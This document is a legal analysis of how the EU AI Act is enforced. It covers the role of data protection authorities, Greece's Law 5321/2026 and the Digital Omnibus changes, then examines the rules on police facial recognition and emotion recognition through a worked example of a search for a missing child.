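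A conflict can also arise inside the DPA. An authority that assesses a biometric system as a notified body and later inspects it as a market surveillance authority may be reluctant to find fault with its own assessment. The Act creates this problem for biometric systems that the police will use, because it gives both roles to the same authority. Regulatory sandboxes create another conflict, because developers who follow the authority's guidance there in good faith are exempt from fines under the AI Act. They are also exempt from GDPR fines if the DPA took an active part and gave guidance on data protection. Separate units, like those at the EDPS, reduce such conflicts, but one person is still in charge of both units.

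The case for DPAs is strong for AI systems used in policing, migration and justice, because any alternative supervisor has to be just as independent and would usually have to learn the field from scratch. The case depends largely on whether governments pay for technical staff for the rest of Annex III, and it is weak for regulated products.

### What member states chose

Pinto counted official or draft plans for 14 of the 27 member states as of 23 July 2025, ten days before the deadline. The other 13 had announced nothing definite. Nine of the 14 plans would make the DPA a market surveillance authority, and five (those of the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland) would give it no role under Article 70. The number of market surveillance authorities ranged from one to 13 per state.

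France later named 17 authorities and assigned its DPA 15 areas of AI use. Adding France and Greece to Pinto's nine gives eleven states, but this total is not reliable for late 2026 because some plans may have changed, other states have since decided, and Bulgaria's plan came from a minor party rather than the government. The total also includes DPAs with narrow remits alongside those with broad ones.

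The EDPB asked, less successfully, that DPAs be the single point of contact. An undated Commission list names contact points for eight states. Three await final adoption, and only Luxembourg's is a DPA. Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia chose communications regulators, Latvia a consumer protection body, Italy its cybersecurity agency and Ireland a government minister. Spain chose its new AI agency, which works alongside the DPA. The list has no entry for Greece, so it probably predates the Greek law.

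### Greece's Law 5321/2026

Greece gave its data protection authority a larger role in supervising AI than most countries did. According to the Hellenic DPA, where Papakonstantinou was an alternate member until 2021, Law 5321/2026 makes it the market surveillance authority for banned practices, for high-risk systems under Annex III and for the Act's disclosure duties. It is also the single point of contact, the authority that receives complaints and a notified body for certain high-risk systems. It runs the national sandbox with EETT, the telecoms and post regulator. The law came roughly a year after the EU deadline.

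The Greek parliament's research service says in its report on the bill, *ΕΚΘΕΣΗ ΕΠΙ ΤΟΥ ΝΟΜΟΣΧΕΔΙΟΥ* (15 July 2026), that the government chose the DPA because the constitution guarantees its independence, it already enforces the GDPR and parts of the Digital Services Act, and the EU had chosen the EDPS for its own institutions. Greece created no new supervisory authority. The bill made EETT the notifying authority and gave it a centre of expertise to support the DPA, which partly answers the objection about engineering skills. Existing product regulators kept responsibility for AI in the products they regulate.

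The research service criticised the bill for not naming the product regulators, because a company could contest a fine by arguing that the wrong authority had imposed it. The bill also let the DPA take over a complaint if another authority failed to assess it within 60 days and then missed a further ten-day deadline. The service doubted that Article 85 of the AI Act allows such a transfer. The rule would help complainants, who otherwise have little recourse against a slow authority.

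Papakonstantinou is not known to have commented on the law, which avoids the "inflation" of agencies that he and De Hert criticised.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

While Greece was strengthening its DPA, the EU was moving some supervision to Brussels. The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 75 to give the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both. The AI Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. According to Digital Policy Alert, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

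The AI Office can inspect premises, impose fines and accept binding commitments from companies. It supervises the providers of these systems, and deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. If an employer uses a recruitment tool that a model developer has built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer and the national authority supervises the employer.

National authorities continue to supervise several fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also supervise systems "provided by law enforcement authorities". As worded, this exception covers software that the police develop but not software that a model developer sells them. When a model developer sells the police a system, a DPA chosen under Article 74(8) would supervise the police force's use of it, while the AI Office would supervise the developer.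 The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it lacks the independence that Article 74(8) requires of national authorities.

A national market surveillance authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies can use the single point of contact to ask the AI Office to investigate. Within four months, the AI Office must either confirm that it will act or explain why it won't. The Omnibus also changes Article 77. According to the European Parliament and Council's recitals, fundamental rights authorities should request a system's documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. Fundamental rights authorities keep any power they have under other laws to go directly to the company.

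A DPA that is not a market surveillance authority cannot use the procedure for referring cases to the AI Office. It can still investigate a chatbot under the GDPR, but it and the AI Office may work on the same product without knowing it. In *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime* (July 2026), Mazur found no provision in the AI Act that directly ensures that DPAs and the AI Office tell each other when they open such cases. She proposes a mandatory notification procedure, which would also reduce the risk of contradictory decisions under the two laws.

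## When should police be allowed to use biometric identification?

Police can use facial recognition live, comparing every passer-by with a watchlist, or search recordings afterwards. The EU's legislators argued over both uses and over emotion recognition, which infers feelings or intentions from faces, voices or other bodily data and need not identify anyone. Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Evangelos Zarkadoulas, then a doctoral student in law at VUB, took a position on all three in *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement* (October 2023), while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act.

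### What the EU institutions wanted

| Police use | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public places | Ban, except to find victims such as missing children, prevent threats to life or terrorism, or find suspects in serious crimes | The same, with more crimes on the list | Ban without exceptions |
| Identification from recordings | High-risk requirements | High-risk requirements | Ban, except for targeted searches after a serious crime, with a judge's prior approval |
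| Emotion recognition | High-risk requirements | High-risk requirements, with no duty to tell suspects | Ban |

The Commission's exception for suspects covered offences on the European Arrest Warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Council added any offence with a maximum sentence of at least five years under national law. Under the Commission's text, a judge or an independent administrative authority had to approve each live search beforehand or, in an emergency, during or after it. Parliament limited searches of recordings to the crimes in Article 83(1) TFEU, such as terrorism, human trafficking, corruption and organised crime.

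Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas thought the Commission and the Council had balanced police needs against fundamental rights, because both allowed live identification only for listed purposes and with outside approval. They called Parliament's approach "flawed". It would have stopped police from using live identification to prevent terrorist attacks or find missing people, especially children. They also thought waiting for a judge's permission to search recordings could give a perpetrator time to escape.

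The article also reports that at a June 2021 meeting of justice and interior ministers, which Zarkadoulas attended, some member states asked for a separate law on police AI. Those governments pointed to the special nature of policing and to the split between the GDPR and the LED, but few others supported them. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas agree that the monopoly on legitimate violence distinguishes police from other public bodies, but they don't call for a separate law.

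### Is their criticism of Parliament fair?

They are right about missing children, and Parliament's text was even more restrictive than they suggest. Article 83(1) includes trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children but not murder or kidnapping, so police looking for a child who had simply vanished could not have used facial recognition on recordings either. But they give no figures on how often live identification has found a missing child or prevented an attack, so they don't show how much police would have lost.

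The complaint that judicial approval causes delay is weaker. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas accept judicial approval for live searches, where police have the least time, because police can ask for it afterwards in an emergency. A similar rule would have fixed the delay problem in Parliament's text on searches of recordings, so their argument supports an exception for urgent cases but not the removal of judicial approval.

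They had some independent support from Gikay (2022), who argued against a total ban on the grounds that the Commission's draft gave police no "blank cheque". Police would have to justify each use, and courts would have to weigh it against the rights of the people affected.

The EDPB and the EDPS disagreed and called for a ban in June 2021, which the 2023 article mentions but doesn't answer. The EDPB later repeated the call in draft guidelines on facial recognition. Access Now (2022), a digital rights group, quotes the EDPB's view that remote biometric identification in public "does not have a place in a democratic society". A judge can limit whom the police look for, but the cameras still have to scan everyone who walks past. Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed* reports that Lareo of the EDPS also worried that once the equipment is in place, even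 for missing children, authorities may find other uses for it. The EDPB's final police guidelines of 2023 were milder. They called remote biometric identification in public "highly undesirable", according to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*.

Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas describe identification from recordings as a "long-standing successful forensic tool". It is also the most common police use of facial recognition, according to the civil liberties organisation CDT Europe (2024), and this is one reason campaigners want stronger safeguards for it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its guide *Remote biometric identification* that police can use old footage to identify journalists or people seeking reproductive healthcare.

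In Austria, police compared a photo from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. The Austrian DPA ruled that the police had acted unlawfully, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, a post by epicenter.works, which filed the complaint. One case doesn't show how often such searches go wrong, but it weakens the argument that searching recordings needs no approval because the tool is well established.

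### Live identification in the adopted Act

In December 2023 the negotiators abandoned Parliament's full ban, as Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* reports. They kept the Commission's design, a ban with exceptions. The current text of Article 5, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows police to use live identification in public places only where strictly necessary to:

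- find specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or search for missing people
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locate or identify a suspect in a crime listed in Annex II that has a maximum sentence of at least four years

The exception for suspects is narrower than either the Commission or the Council wanted. Annex II lists 16 offences, half as many as the European Arrest Warrant list, and the Council's extra category of offences is gone.

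A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start immediately but must request approval within 24 hours. If the request is refused, police must stop and delete all data and results. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must also notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use.

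Police may use live identification only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. Each state decides whether to pass such a law and which of the listed aims it covers. In states without one, Parliament's full ban remains the default.

States can also adopt stricter rules than the Act's, which answers an objection to the 2021 draft. The law professor Lilian Edwards had warned that the EU's "ban" might override stronger national protection, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation*.

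In July 2026 the EU warned that Italy's plans for facial recognition conflicted with the AI Act, according to *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026). Italy had nevertheless switched on live facial recognition by 1 October, according to *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026).

The Act also leaves a gap that matters for counter-terrorism, because it doesn't apply to AI that an authority, even a police force, uses exclusively for national security. *Automating authority*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, calls the Act's security exemptions a "cop out". According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices emphasise a narrow reading of such exclusions.

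### Recordings and Article 26(10)

For searches of recordings, the Act requires outside approval, as Parliament demanded, but gives police more time to get it. Under Article 26(10), which the European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces, police searching for a suspected or convicted person must request approval in advance or within 48 hours. An administrative authority can give it if a court can review the decision. The rule isn't limited to a list of serious crimes, so police can also search recordings after a burglary. Every search must be linked to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of crime or a specific missing person.

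The 48-hour window largely meets Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas's objection about delay. But an exception could remove much of the rule's effect. Police need no approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

If a shop camera films a burglar, comparing the burglar's face with a police database probably counts as initial identification, but searching the city's footage for a suspect whom police have already named does not. It is less clear whether further searches count if the first finds nobody and police try a second database or look for the unknown face in other footage. The Austrian protest search would probably have needed no approval under this rule, although it led police to an innocent person. Svenja Hahn, a liberal member of the European Parliament, objected that the final text let police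 search recordings without court approval and that the December 2023 deal had not allowed this, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*.

The boundary between live and recorded footage is also uncertain. Identification is live if it happens "without a significant delay", but the Act doesn't define how long a significant delay is. Identification after a short delay still counts as live, so that police can't avoid the stricter rules by waiting briefly. According to the European Commission's *Recital 95* page, searches of recordings must be limited to particular people, places and times and use a closed set of lawfully acquired footage.

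On 9 January 2026, Zarkadoulas returned to Article 26(10) in an *EU Law Live* op-ed with a title that begins "Drawing the Line in Post-Time Remote Biometric Identification". It is about how the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems should interpret the paragraph. The Cyber and Data Security Lab lists Zarkadoulas as the only author, so the op-ed is not evidence of Papakonstantinou's view. Papakonstantinou is not known to have commented on the adopted Article 26(10).

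Governments also tried to influence the AI Act's guidelines. According to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*, Ireland led a letter later that month, backed by 23 member states, asking that the guidelines not undermine law enforcement.

The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on the duties of providers and deployers will follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). The draft therefore leaves the question open. The Commission accepted comments until 23 July (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). There is still time to answer the question before Article 26(10) starts to apply on 2 December 2027.

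### Private firms and emotion recognition

Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas asked why the Commission seemed to trust private companies more than police. Article 5 of its draft AI Act restricted live biometric identification only when police used it, and companies using emotion recognition would only have had to tell people about it.

Most of the rules on biometric identification by companies are in the GDPR. Article 9, which restricts the use of sensitive data, covers biometric data used to identify people. One exception is explicit consent, but a shop can't realistically get that from everyone who passes its cameras. According to Holistic AI's copy of the official text, *Recital 39*, data protection authorities have already used Article 9 to prohibit remote biometric identification. Euronews (2023) reports that the Italian and Greek authorities fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company,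 millions of euros for collecting people's faces without a legal basis. The Law Enforcement Directive lets police identify people without their consent, so EU law as a whole has given police more freedom than companies to use biometric identification.

The Council addressed one remaining gap by extending the police rules to anyone working on a police force's behalf, and the adopted Act does the same. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas saw this as a restriction on private contractors. According to Biometric Update's *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU*, Statewatch had read an earlier Council text from 2021 as allowing contractors to do such work. Both readings make sense, since a rule for contractors implies that police may use them.

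Article 9 of the GDPR covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone, so it may not apply to a company that uses emotion recognition to measure customers' moods anonymously. The adopted AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police can still use it on suspects if they meet the high-risk requirements, as the Commission and the Council proposed. They do not always have to tell the suspect.

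The law is now stricter about emotion recognition for employers than for police interviewers. This is close to what Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas wanted, but they never discuss whether emotion recognition works. Recital 44 of the Act raises serious concerns about its scientific basis, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Those concerns apply as much to police interviews as to offices, so Parliament's ban is easier to defend for police interviews than for searches for missing children.

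### How the Law Enforcement Directive fits in

Article 10 of the LED allows police to use biometric data to identify someone only if this is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. One of three grounds must also apply: a law authorises the processing, the processing protects someone's vital interests, or the person being identified has clearly made the data public.

For live identification in public places, the AI Act is more specific than the Law Enforcement Directive (LED). According to Holistic AI's *Recital 38*, police can't use the grounds in Article 10 of the LED to go beyond what Article 5 of the Act allows. National law must still provide the legal basis that Article 8 of the LED requires for any police processing of personal data, because the Act doesn't provide one.

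Police searches of recordings must still meet the test in Article 10 of the LED, and Article 26(10) of the AI Act adds approval and reporting duties. A judge can therefore approve a search under the AI Act that is still unlawful under the LED because it wasn't strictly necessary. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* argues that police can't search recordings until their country updates its law to meet the Act's conditions. That goes too far until Article 26(10) applies, but police already need a legal basis under the LED.

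The 2023 article mentions the LED only as a precedent for a separate police law. This makes the institutions' three texts look more different than they were, because the strict necessity test would have applied to recordings under all of them. This limited treatment is surprising because Papakonstantinou had already analysed the directive. De Hert and Papakonstantinou (2016) noted in *The New Police and Criminal Justice Data Protection Directive* that it had a reputation as the "much overlooked" part of the EU's data protection reform, but they expected its effects on police data to be "fundamental". This was a good prediction for facial recognition, because the LED will remain the main EU limit on searches of recordings until December 2027.

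### A live search for a missing child

Suppose a seven-year-old girl disappears from a city's main railway station at 4 p.m., and police want to use the station's cameras to search for her face that evening.

Police can use live biometric identification to find a missing person only if national law allows it. Without such a law, the AI Act's ban applies even if the person's life is in danger. Under the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) alone, police could have argued that the search protected the person's vital interests, but the AI Act rules out that justification.

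If national law allows the search, police can start immediately, then request approval within 24 hours and register the system later. The Act makes no similar exception for the fundamental rights impact assessment, so a police force that wants to be ready to search for a missing child has to complete it in advance.

The judge must weigh the danger to the girl against the effects on the thousands of travellers whose faces the cameras scan. A search of one station for one evening is easier to justify than a week-long search of the whole city. The LED's general principles also apply, so police can't keep the travellers' biometric data longer than the search requires or use that data to build another database.

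At 6 p.m. the system reports a match on a platform, where the girl seems to be with a man. Officers have to check the match and the circumstances before they detain him, because the Act forbids basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

If there is no match, police may turn to the afternoon's recordings. Under Article 26(10), they will be able to search these for the girl without a judge's approval, because the approval rule covers only people suspected or convicted of a crime. If the footage shows a man leading her away, comparing his face with a police database probably counts as initial identification, which needs no approval either. If police identify him and then search other stations' recordings for him, they must request approval within 48 hours. Each of these searches must also be strictly necessary under the LED.
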